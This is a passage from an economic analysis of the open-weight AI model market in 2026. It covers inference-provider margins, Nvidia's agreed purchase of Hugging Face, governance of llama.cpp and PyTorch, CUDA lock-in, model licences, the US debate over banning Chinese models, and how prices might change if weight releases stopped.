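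Independent inference providers had a harder start. They mostly rent chips from the big clouds and rent them out again, which Mandaro and Palazzolo write has lowered some of their margins. A cloud company that also hosts open models is therefore both their supplier and their competitor. Some hosts have begun to buy their own chips. They then keep the cloud company's 15 cents in the worked example, but they bear the loss if demand falls.

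Even so, they are growing quickly. Together AI and Fireworks have each passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, and Fireworks raised money in July at a valuation of $17.5 billion. It hopes to raise its gross margin to 60 percent by using its chips more efficiently. Newcomer's *Margin Concerns Fade for Baseten, Fireworks & Others as Revenues Skyrocket* reports that investors have stopped worrying about whether such companies have a defensible position. That is some evidence against the theory that chip owners capture all the gains, although fast growth during a shortage doesn't show that the margins will last. Their revenues are also still tiny compared with those of Nvidia, which sells about $1 billion of products every 19 hours.

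### How much of the growth came from open models?

If Together AI and Fireworks spend half of $2 billion a year on computing, that is $250 million a quarter. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by $58.8 billion in a year. The two hosts' spending equals less than half a percent of that increase, and only part of the spending goes to Nvidia. Cloud companies buy chips up front and collect the rent over years, so the hosts' effect on chip sales could be several times larger than their current spending, but it would still be small.

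This estimate leaves out open models that run on the big clouds, in China or on companies' own machines, and nobody has published a total for those. Lambert describes nearly exponential growth in the tokens that specialist hosts process. But the open-model business missing from public figures would have to be very large for open models to explain most of Nvidia's growth. Anthropic alone has committed $900.9 billion, mostly to computing.

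Not every token from an open model adds to demand for chips, either. A company that moves its customer service from Claude to DeepSeek would have needed chips anyway. Taboga argues that cheaper tokens increased total use, and calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource as it becomes more efficient to use. Demirer and colleagues doubt that the paradox applies, because a host that cut its price earned about the same revenue as before. Some of its extra customers presumably came from other hosts of the same model, so use across the whole market would respond even less to lower prices.

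However, demand for chips can rise even if customers' total spending doesn't. Suppose a company spends $100 on a closed model priced at $10 per million tokens, of which $2 pays for computing. It gets 10 million tokens, and $20 goes to computing. If it switches to an open model priced at $2.50 per million tokens, with the same $2 for computing, its $100 buys 40 million tokens, and $80 goes to computing. The company's demand for chips quadruples because most of the money that went to the closed vendor's margin now pays for more computing.

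But closed vendors also spend their margins on chips. If the vendor in the example had spent $60 of its $80 margin on training its next model, $80 would have gone to computing before the switch as well. Anthropic's spending is close to this. In the first half of 2026, it spent 74 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving customers and computing for research, most of it on research. Fireworks spends at most about 50 cents of each dollar on serving customers, plus whatever it spends on computing for its own research. Chip owners may therefore receive less when a dollar of revenue moves from Anthropic to Fireworks.

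Anthropic may be unusual, since Activant Capital estimates that inference takes about two thirds of all AI computing. But chipmakers and cloud companies would probably have boomed without open models, and they can't count on gaining when customers switch to an open model.

### What happened to open-source databases

Software companies and cloud providers have fought over the profits from open-source software before. Taboga notes that Amazon built a business on open-source database software it didn't own. MongoDB, Elastic and Redis, which make such software, eventually changed their licences to stop cloud companies from selling it without paying them.

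MongoDB changed its licence first, in October 2018. The new licence requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the code for the entire service, which no large cloud company would want to do. Three months later, Amazon launched a database that imitated MongoDB's interface without using the newly licensed code. MongoDB's revenue still grew from about $270 million in the year to January 2019 to about $2 billion six years later, mostly from its own hosted service. That service runs on machines rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so those companies still earn money from MongoDB's customers.

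Amazon began selling Elastic's search software as a hosted service in 2015. When Elastic restricted the software's licence in January 2021, Amazon took the last open version and developed it separately as OpenSearch. Redis restricted its licence in March 2024, and within days Amazon, Google and Oracle were backing a free replacement, Valkey. Elastic added an open-source licence again in 2024 and Redis did the same in 2025, but both replacements still exist.

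The cloud companies kept most of their freedom because they could afford to maintain the old code. Maintaining an old AI model would be harder. If Moonshot stopped letting Amazon host its new releases, Amazon could keep running an older release, but that model would be out of date within months, and improving it substantially would require a lot of training. Moonshot's terms for K3 and Meta's requirement that larger companies using Muse Spark Open sign a separate agreement could therefore work better than Elastic's licence did.

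A model developer is also in a weaker position than a database company because its product is easier to replace. Moving a bank's records to a new database can take years, while a host can replace K3 with another open model in days. Amazon has its own open model, Ergo. If developers of open models ask for too large a share of the 50 cents that a host keeps, hosts can promote a free alternative.

### What could erode these profits

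Rival chips threaten Nvidia more than they threaten cloud companies. Google and Amazon already design their own, and Anthropic has discussed having Samsung manufacture a custom chip for it. Grogan argues that Nvidia faces more competition in inference than in training, because buyers care mainly about the cost of each token. Software written for Nvidia's chips slows the switch to rival chips. A cloud company with its own chip could keep much of the 15 cents that goes to Nvidia in the worked example, or pass it on to customers.

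A custom chip avoids Nvidia's margin but still needs memory, which makes up roughly 40 to 50 percent of the cost of the parts in an AI chip, by Matsuoka's estimate. The contract price of ordinary memory rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Some of Nvidia's profit could therefore move to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, whose market is just as concentrated.

China may escape this problem by making its own memory. In June 2026 a Chinese supercomputer, LineShine, ranked first among the world's supercomputers, using 40,960 processors and memory that were all made domestically. Matsuoka cautions that LineShine doesn't yet show that China can run AI models more cheaply. If China eventually can, open Chinese models could run on chips whose profits go to neither Nvidia nor the American clouds.

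Local devices would hurt cloud companies most. A law firm that runs a small open model on a machine in its office pays no rent to Amazon, though it still has to buy a chip, perhaps from Nvidia. Matsuoka expects many companies outside the United States to go straight to such machines because they don't want to send their data to American providers. But a machine that often sits idle costs more per token. He cites a study in which a million output tokens cost from $0.21 to $15.25 on identical H100s, depending on how busy the chips were. An office that uses its machine for an hour a day would probably save money by sharing a host's chips with other customers.

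Overbuilding could do more damage than any of these. In Matsuoka's model, companies' announced plans expand capacity 2.6-fold by 2029, while each token needs 30 percent less memory traffic every year. If token use grows by half each year, the share of capacity in use after three years is

1.5³ × 0.7³ / 2.6 = 0.45.

More than half of the capacity would then be idle, and hosts and clouds would have to cut prices to fill it. Token use has to double every year to keep nearly all the chips busy. It grew faster than that in 2026, but Matsuoka's own judgement is that a crash by 2030 and continued control by a changing group of chip owners each have a 25 percent chance. In a crash, customers would get very cheap tokens from open models, and whoever had bought chips at the highest prices would bear much of the cost.

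## Who controls the hubs and software that open models depend on?

Besides chips, anyone who wants to run an open model needs a site to download it from and several layers of software, nearly all of them free. Akimitsu argues that an upstream input is often such a small share of a product's cost that a price rise barely matters, so the real threat is losing the input. By the same reasoning, the important questions about free software are who could withhold it or fail to maintain it, and how hard it would be to replace.

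### From the download to the first answer

Suppose an engineer at an insurance company wants to run Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on a machine in the office. The engineer types the model's name into a program, which fetches the files from Hugging Face in a format called safetensors. If many colleagues will use the model at once, the engineer will probably load it with vLLM, which handles many requests together. vLLM relies on PyTorch, a framework that turns the description of a model into operations on large grids of numbers. On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch carries out those operations through CUDA, Nvidia's software.

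On a laptop, the engineer would more likely use llama.cpp, which doesn't need PyTorch to run a model. It reads a different file format, GGUF, and can store each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16. That shrinks the model from 54 gigabytes to about 14, with some loss of accuracy.

| Step | Usual choice | Who controls it | Replacements | Rough cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Hugging Face | A private company that Nvidia has agreed to buy | Alibaba's ModelScope, a private copy, file sharing | Minutes for one model, far more for a whole community |
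| File format | Safetensors or GGUF | PyTorch Foundation; llama.cpp's maintainers | Either one, after conversion | Usually minutes |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch Foundation | Google's JAX | Little for users, months for a lab with its own training code |
| Serving program | vLLM or llama.cpp | PyTorch Foundation; a team at Hugging Face | SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Days of testing |
| Chip software | CUDA | Nvidia | AMD's ROCm, Google's TPU software, Huawei's CANN | New chips, plus days to months of engineering |

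No single organisation controls every step, which limits what any one of them can do but makes the whole less reliable. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, said in March 2026 that local models often work badly with coding agents because they rely on a long chain of fragile components that different parties develop (quoted by Willison). A closed vendor can test the whole chain itself.

### Hugging Face and its buyer

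Hugging Face hosts about three million models and makes money by selling private and managed versions of its services to companies. Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm invested in it in 2023. They compete with each other, and each could use the site because none of the others owned it. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned down a further $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 because it didn't want a single dominant investor.

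On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which Stanciuc's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026) calculates is about 86 times annual revenue. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNBC that he had approached Nvidia himself (Euronews, 2026). When rumours of the deal surfaced, one of the main worries was that Nvidia would restrict the site to favour CUDA and its own chips, according to HotHardware's *It's Official*. The sale still needs regulators' approval, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies hadn't changed their timetable.

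Hugging Face can remove a model from its site or gate it, which means that users must accept conditions before they download it. Developers usually decide whether to gate their own models, as Meta did with Llama. But in 2022 Hugging Face itself restricted and then disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board. This power would matter more if the US government banned Chinese models, because Hugging Face is an American company and would have to comply.

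In its announcement, Nvidia promises that developers won't need its chips to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it, and that the site will keep supporting rival chips, other clouds and every model builder. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* notes that Nvidia made these commitments in a blog post. The commitments also leave room for milder favouritism, since Nvidia could make new features work on its own chips first or show its own models more prominently. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) identifies this kind of steering as the thing to watch.

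Nvidia could also learn who is deploying which models. Techzine notes that this information alone would show the company where to push its products. If a bank starts testing a large open model, for example, Nvidia's sales team might learn of it before AMD's.

Nvidia has a reason to keep the site attractive to developers. Several of its biggest customers are designing their own chips, and Nvidia sees open models as a future source of revenue (Fortune, 2026). Driving developers away would put that revenue at risk, but Nvidia has no such reason to make AMD's chips as convenient to use as its own.

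The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden. It also covers Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps companies use AI chips efficiently, and SchedMD, which develops open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers (鲍, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*). None of this proves wrongdoing. Nvidia made similar promises of neutrality when it tried to buy the chip designer Arm in 2020, and it abandoned that deal in 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block it.

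### What moving to a foundation changes

In April 2026, five months before the sale, Hugging Face handed one important component, the safetensors file format, to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Hugging Face had developed safetensors because older model files could contain hidden code that ran as soon as somebody opened them. daily.dev reports that the foundation now holds the trademark and governs the code, while Hugging Face's maintainers stay on the technical committee. Nvidia therefore won't own the format if the sale goes through, though it will employ some of the people who develop it.

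In 2022, Meta handed PyTorch, which it had created and controlled, to a new foundation. The foundation's first board had members from Meta, AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. "Igniting Innovation" (Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle, 2024) found that Meta contributed less after the handover and outside companies contributed more. The increase came mainly from makers of complementary products such as chips, and the paper found no such change among companies that simply use PyTorch.

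This makes sense if chipmakers worried that Meta might change direction after they had invested in supporting PyTorch. The move made it harder for any one company to set the terms, but it shared Meta's influence mostly with other large companies. Meta also remains active. According to It's FOSS's *PyTorch Foundation Expands Its Open Source AI Portfolio With Helion and Safetensors*, Meta has contributed Helion, a tool for writing chip-level code, and the foundation is merging Meta's software for phones and other small devices into PyTorch.

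The PyTorch Foundation also hosts vLLM, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). Berkeley researchers released vLLM in 2023. Their main idea was to store a model's records of earlier tokens in small blocks, which wastes less memory and lets the program serve more users at once. In January 2026, several of vLLM's leading developers founded a company, Inferact, with $150 million from investors. Inferact might keep its best improvements for paying customers, but it can't withdraw the existing code, and SGLang, another free program, does much the same job.

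### Three years of contributions to llama.cpp

Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's first Llama model on a MacBook, and warned that it was "hacked in an evening" (Willison, 2026). LM Studio and many other applications now depend on it. Gerganov set up a small company to develop the software. In February 2026 he and the core team became employees of Hugging Face, and the code kept its permissive licence.

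In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied who does the project's work. They collected all 7,681 changes that its maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They inferred each change's purpose from the files it touched, and its author's employer from email addresses and profiles. Widder also co-wrote the best-known critique of open AI.

Individuals' share of accepted changes fell from about 65 percent in the first few quarters to about 30 percent by 2026, while the combined share from company employees and the core team rose. The project began with ordinary processors, but it now supports 17 backends, or kinds of chip software, and most of its hardware work concerns graphics chips and other accelerators.

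| Backend | Chipmaker | Accepted changes | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Nvidia | about 800 | 24.3% |
| Metal | Apple | about 420 | 8.7% |
| SYCL | Intel | about 280 | 4.5% |
| CANN | Huawei | about 130 | 6.3% |

Some ready-made versions of llama.cpp are built for a particular chipmaker's hardware, and the version for Nvidia chips accounts for about half of the downloads of these. Nvidia's share of revenue from AI accelerators is higher, at 80 to 90 percent. Rival chips therefore seem to have a larger share on people's own machines than in data centres, though download counts are only a rough guide to use.

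Lee and colleagues conclude that local AI widens participation but moves "capture" into the infrastructure that runs models. Their counts support only part of this. The share of contributions made by individuals could have fallen because companies joined in, even if individuals contributed more than before. The counts also give a corrected typo the same weight as a month's work. Many contributors have no identifiable employer, so some people counted as individuals may work for companies, and some counted as company contributors may not.

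Nvidia's engineers made only a small minority of the 800 changes to the CUDA backend. The most active contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, working in a personal capacity. The number of changes reflects how many people own Nvidia chips and want llama.cpp to work well on them. Nvidia gets this work mostly for free but doesn't direct it.

The best evidence for capture comes from llama.cpp's backend for Vulkan, an open standard for programming graphics chips from any manufacturer. Nvidia's share of the work on this backend rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by 2026. One of its engineers added support for a feature that exists only on Nvidia chips, and another contributor immediately asked for a version that would work on other chips. Lee and colleagues see this as an incumbent steering shared code towards its own hardware. However, the Nvidia feature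 didn't slow down other chips, and llama.cpp gained support for the cross-vendor equivalent within weeks. The study gives no example of maintainers turning away work that helped AMD or Intel, which would be stronger evidence of capture.

It also found, more worryingly for users, that the median model developer contributed nothing to the code that runs its own models. Developers made 6.7 percent of the changes to this code, while the core team made 34.4 percent and people with no known affiliation made 30.2 percent. When a lab publishes a model with an unusual design, laptop owners have to wait for somebody else to make it work. The core team can therefore influence which models people can run first, and its members now work for Hugging Face.

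Hugging Face engineers also wrote the script that converts files from its site to GGUF and the feature that lets llama.cpp download models directly. Both save users time and make Hugging Face the easiest place to get a model, even for someone who never opens its website.

### How CUDA ties software to Nvidia

CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2007, lets programmers write kernels, which are small programs that run on thousands of parts of a chip at once. Nvidia also supplies kernels optimised for common operations, such as multiplying grids of numbers, and software that lets thousands of chips work together. A program compiled for CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's licence forbids reverse-engineering such programs to translate them for other chips.

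PyTorch hides most of this, so a model that uses only its standard operations can usually run on an AMD chip with few changes. The difficulty comes from operations that PyTorch doesn't have or runs too slowly. Suppose a new model uses 97 standard operations and three that its developer wrote in CUDA. An AMD owner can't run the model at full speed until somebody rewrites those three. If that takes two months, the wait is longer than the half-life of a model on Vercel's gateway, which was six weeks in November 2026. Full-speed AMD support could therefore come late for each new model, even if every model eventually gets it.

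Two rival chipmakers, AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads, reduce the delay by offering commands that closely match CUDA's. In llama.cpp, they mostly add short files that replace each CUDA command with their own equivalent when the program is compiled, so they benefit from everyone else's work on the CUDA backend. But Nvidia still decides what the commands look like, and its rivals have to follow.

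### Running and training without CUDA

Google has the strongest alternative to Nvidia's chips and CUDA software. It trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, with its own software, and Anthropic uses TPUs as well as Amazon's chips. So CUDA isn't necessary for building a frontier model. But Google and Anthropic both have large teams of specialists who can write chip-level code. A company that only wants to use an open model needs much less expertise, because vLLM can also run on TPUs. In either case, a customer who moves to TPUs depends on Google instead of Nvidia.

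AMD's ROCm is mostly open source and has a better record for running models than for training them. In 2024 Meta said that it served all live traffic for its largest Llama model on AMD chips. In 2025 the company Zyphra announced a model that it had trained entirely on AMD hardware, but the model had only about 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's 2025 agreement to buy a huge number of AMD chips suggests that a large customer can overcome the software problems, but it isn't evidence that a ten-person startup can.

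Huawei's CANN matters most in China, where export controls limit the supply of Nvidia chips. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5, which it released in February 2026, entirely on Huawei chips. If so, a developer of near-frontier open models has already managed without CUDA at every stage. Switching may still be difficult. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei chips in 2025 but went back to Nvidia's after repeated failures. Huawei has since begun to publish CANN's code, which should help outsiders fix some of its problems.

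Overall, CUDA constrains people who use open models less than it constrains people who train them. Open weights may reduce this constraint further, because any chipmaker can download them and tune its software for the model. AMD, for example, would need the developer's cooperation to do this for a closed model.

### Copies, mirrors and forks

Defenders of open tools reply, with good examples, that none of this control is secure because users can copy a hub's files and fork its software.

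China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. Developers there download the same models from mirror sites or use Alibaba's ModelScope. Hugging Face's software library uses the company's own address by default, as noze notes, but users can replace it by changing one setting. Mistral, the French developer, released its first model in 2023 without a hub by posting a link for a file-sharing network.

Copies also protect users when a developer withdraws a model. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its files from Hugging Face, including a widely used version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Other people soon uploaded copies. Programs that loaded the model from its old address stopped working until someone edited them, though this was easy to fix.

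Mirroring the largest models is expensive, however. Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes, so if a mirror's operator pays $0.05 per gigabyte sent, 1,000 downloads cost $70,000. A university could keep a copy for its own use but would struggle to serve downloads worldwide. A mirror also lacks the discussions, ratings and links between models that help people choose among three million of them.

Hugging Face found that it had little control over a program that others could replace. In July 2023 it changed the licence of Text Generation Inference, its program for serving models, so that companies would need permission to sell it as a service. Some users built on the last open version, and many chose vLLM. Hugging Face restored the open licence nine months later, and by the end of 2025 it was recommending vLLM and other programs instead of its own.

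llama.cpp has forks too. Iwan Kawrakow, who developed many of its methods for compressing models, maintains a version that runs faster on some machines. But a fork has to keep up with new releases. llama.cpp supports 104 families of models, and Chinese developers alone added nine in the last quarter of 2025. One expert can improve a copy of the code, while maintaining all of it takes a paid team.

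After Nvidia's purchase, the people who decide whether to accept code for AMD, Apple and Huawei chips would work for Nvidia. If they neglected that code, AMD or Apple could easily afford to hire maintainers for a fork, and the threat of a fork may be enough to keep the project neutral. Volunteers and small companies would need help to do the same. Lee and colleagues propose public funding for this kind of maintenance, and a rule that developers of large open models must supply tested code for at least one alternative to CUDA. The rule would help rival chipmakers, but it would also make publishing a model more expensive, which would burden a small lab more than Alibaba.

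## What happens to competition if firms stop releasing weights?

If every developer stopped publishing weights, existing open models would still work. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 could keep using it for decades. Customers can lose access to a closed model, as they did when a US export-control order cut them off from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026. But existing open models would stay the same, so they would put less and less pressure on the prices of closed models as those improved.

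### How quickly customers move on

Cawley reported that by November, the half-life of a model on Vercel's gateway was about six weeks. If each model's traffic halved every six weeks and new models arrived at a steady rate, only 5 percent of tokens would go to models more than six months old. In July the share was 19 percent, according to Vercel. Either turnover sped up between July and November, or some older models keep their users unusually long.

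A new open model can displace its predecessor quickly. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 took 76 percent of its family's June tokens on Vercel's gateway, although it was available for only the last two weeks of the month. But an older model's share can also fall because the new model brings in new traffic. Kimi K3 had 82 percent of all Kimi traffic by the end of July, but most of K3's traffic was new, and use of the older Kimi models had fallen only slightly.

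Customers who want a new model don't necessarily want the best one. The investor Tunguz found that, among the most-used models on OpenRouter from November 2025 to May 2026, more than four fifths of tokens went to models that scored over 10 percent below the best available.

The half-life measures how quickly people switch while newer models keep arriving. If firms stopped releasing weights, many customers would have less reason to leave the old open models, so the half-life overstates how fast those models would lose their competitive effect.

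### A market in which releases stop

The quality ladder gives a rough idea of what would happen to prices. In the earlier example, the closed model had quality 10, the open model had quality 8, and each cost 1 to run. Suppose the closed model improves by 2 points every three months, so the open model starts three months behind, about the lag Raschka measured in December 2026. Suppose also that the open model's developer never releases another open model.

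| Months since the last open release | Closed model's quality | Closed price if releases had continued | Closed price with the ageing open model | Closed price with no open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.50 |
| 6 | 14 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 7.50 |
| 12 | 18 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 9.50 |
| 24 | 26 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 13.50 |

The closed model's price triples within a year, and the vendor's profit rises from 0.50 to 2.50 per potential buyer. The old open model still keeps the price 3.50 below what a vendor with no open rival would charge, but that saving shrinks from 64 percent of the no-rival price to 26 percent after two years.

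Market shares don't change in this example. Half the buyers choose the closed model throughout, and 37.5 percent choose the open one, so a regulator who watched only the open models' share of use would see nothing wrong. No buyer is worse off than on the first day, because the closed model improves by at least as much as its price rises. But buyers lose most of the benefit they would have had from further open releases.

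Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, compares open models to generic drugs, which force drug companies to earn their profits from newer treatments. Without open models, he argues, the leading labs would have far more power over prices. The comparison fits the table well, since the vendor there can charge only for its lead over the last free model. But a new drug may take a decade to develop, while AI labs release better models every few months.

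The example leaves out competition among closed vendors, which could hold prices down without any open model. In the earlier version with two closed vendors of quality 10 and 9, removing the open model raised the leader's profit by only about 15 percent. So the result depends a lot on whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stay close in quality and keep competing.

Buyers do not always value higher quality, because some tasks can only be done so well. If an open model already sorts an insurer's post without mistakes, a better closed model is worth no more to the insurer, and the old weights remain a good alternative. They may also become cheaper to run as chips improve. A halt in releases would most hurt customers whose work gets more valuable with every improvement in the model, such as software companies that use coding agents.

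However, prices might rise sooner than the table indicates. A company that expects an open model to have no successor has less reason to spend weeks adapting its software to that model, so its threat to leave a closed vendor becomes less believable straight away.

### Closing and reopening

OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta have each moved both toward and away from releasing weights. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, published it nine months later, kept GPT-3 closed and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. According to Alderson, Alibaba has increasingly offered new models only through its own service at first, and it never releases the weights of some versions. But in 2026 it opened a smaller version of Qwen 3.8-Max, which had been closed.

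Amazon's change of position is perhaps the most surprising. At a conference in late 2025, Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, said of open models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away", according to RedMonk. A year later, Amazon published the weights of Ergo.

A developer can also weaken a release's effect on competition by delaying it, because other hosts can't offer the model until the weights are published. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers have often taken a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. If a model's use halves every six weeks, 82 percent of its lifetime use is still to come after a 12-day delay, but only 19 percent after a 100-day delay. With the longer delay, the developer could serve most of the model's lifetime use without competition from other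 hosts and still call the model open.

On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. Other hosts can undercut DeepSeek if it has published the weights and they have enough chips. If DeepSeek kept its next model closed, customers who wanted that model would have to pay DeepSeek's price.

Alderson thinks the trend is towards closing, though he notes that DeepSeek's licences have become more permissive. He wrote before Meta's return to open weights and Amazon's release, so the trend looks less clear now. About half of the 96 models RedMonk tracks are open in some way. Because a handful of companies make nearly all of the best open models, a few decisions to stop releasing weights may be a greater risk than a gradual trend.

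### What the licences withhold

A developer can publish weights and still limit who competes with them.

| Licence | Example | Who needs separate permission | Main condition for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | GLM 5.2 | Nobody | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | Muse Glimmer | Nobody | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.6 | Nobody | Display the model's name if the product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
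| Llama community licence | Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model | Display "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's rules on acceptable use |
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark Open | Companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue | Display "Built with Muse" |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences with almost the same effect on competition. Both let a company sell the model's output in direct competition with the developer. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to any patents that contributors hold over the work, which protects companies that host the model from patent suits by those contributors.

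Llama's limit of 700 million users was aimed at a few giants, such as Google and Apple. It hardly affected the inference providers whose competition lowers the price of an open model, because none of them had nearly that many users. But Muse Spark Open's limit is $20 million in monthly revenue. Fireworks and Together AI each take in more than $80 million a month, so both would need Meta's agreement to sell the model. Kimi K2.6's terms only require such companies to display a name, but Moonshot tightened its terms for K3.

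A licence that lets the developer collect money from hosts also benefits closed vendors. Suppose the developer of the open model in the quality ladder takes a fifth of each host's revenue. Hosts then have to charge 1.25 instead of 1 to cover their costs, so the closed vendor can raise its price from 2.00 to about 2.13, and its profit rises by 27 percent. But the fee might pay for the next open model. A somewhat restrictive licence could therefore do more for competition over several years than a permissive one whose developer runs out of money.

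### The American debate over Chinese models

In the summer of 2026, the US government itself came close to removing much of the open competition. Within days of Kimi K3's launch in July, officials were discussing how to restrict Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quoted a source close to the administration as saying that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, called the leading closed labs a "duopoly" in revenue and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

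The officials publicly complained that Moonshot had distilled American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, were "on the table", according to Lawfare. The Commerce Department was also investigating Moonshot and other Chinese companies over their use of restricted Nvidia chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that these accusations let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general.

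Officials privately considered going further, with options that included sanctions, a blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with those makers, according to The Decoder, citing the New York Times. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce against weights that people can already download. But K3 is so large that most of its customers have to rent access from a hosting company, so a ban that covered hosting could stop nearly all of the price competition even if people kept their copies of the weights.

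Buyers would then have to rely on American open models. In early December, the best of these was almost twice as far behind the closed frontier as the best Chinese open model. In the quality ladder, widening the gap that much raises the closed vendor's price from 2.00 to 2.90 and nearly doubles its profit. Smaller companies would probably be affected most. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that American companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to fine-tune.

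### The letter and its signatories

The industry replied on 24 July with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter Microsoft published. Its signatories asked the government to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing, invest in shared training data and tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, and the letter does not mention China.

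Most of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their clouds. Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten could hardly exist without open models. Replit, a coding company, buys a lot of AI. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes its president as saying that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

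OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, since it sells closed models that compete with K3. Forlini suggests that it feared a government that decides which models companies may offer. OpenAI had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Signing also let the largest companies endorse competition without giving up anything specific, since the letter doesn't commit any company to publish a model, keep its licences permissive or charge its competitors fair prices for computing.

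Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban as protectionist and ineffective, but called for tighter limits on chip exports to China, action against distillation, and stronger safety testing of all models. The first two would mainly hurt the Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic, while testing would apply to Anthropic as well. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly proposes requiring any model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before anyone can sell it in the United States. That would keep the market open to Chinese models that pass. But a test that costs every developer the same amount takes up a larger share of a small lab's budget, so its effect on competition would depend partly on who paid.

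The administration backed away from a general ban. In late July it reportedly preferred bans on specific models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The AI framework the White House released soon afterwards left out open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) noted that it didn't settle what would happen to Chinese ones. By September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The threat of sanctions may still have had some effect, because a bank that plans to use a model for five years will hesitate if the government might blacklist its developer.

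### What competition authorities have concluded

Competition authorities have generally welcomed open weights but doubted that firms would keep releasing them or that releases would be enough to protect competition. In June 2023, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that a company could use open releases to attract customers and data, then close its system once it had grown. That September, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) listed a lasting mix of open and closed models among its principles for a healthy AI market. In its April 2024 update, the CMA was more worried about control of chips and data, incumbents' hold on users, and more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few companies.

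On 10 July 2024, FTC staff wrote that open-weight models could increase innovation, cut costs and give consumers more choice. Two weeks later the FTC, the US Justice Department, the European Commission and the CMA again emphasised control of scarce inputs and deals between large firms and startups in a joint statement on AI competition. On 30 July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights rather than restrict them for the time being. Fortune (2024) described the NTIA's report as the US government's first on the dispute between open and closed developers.

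All of these statements came before DeepSeek's R1, so they concern what open weights might do more than what they had done. Later statements add little. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic and warned that the partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to switch clouds. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models but left each developer to decide whether to publish. None of these bodies has required a company to keep releasing weights.

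### Ways to make the pressure last

Governments could fund open models. A public model would need regular replacement, but it wouldn't have to match the frontier to hold down prices. If a public laboratory released a new model every year, each six months behind the closed leader at release, the closed price in the quality ladder would rise from 3 to 7 over the year and drop back to 3 with the next release. If all releases stopped, the price would reach 14 after three years.

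The Swiss model Apertus shows that a public consortium can train a large model, but it was much more than six months behind the frontier. Staying within six months would take far more money, every year. It would also get harder if companies stopped publishing both their methods and their weights, because a public laboratory would have less to copy. Paying a company to publish a model it was about to retire might cost governments less. Ordering companies to publish could lead them to charge more before publication, as in the openness trap, and might discourage them from training the model at all.

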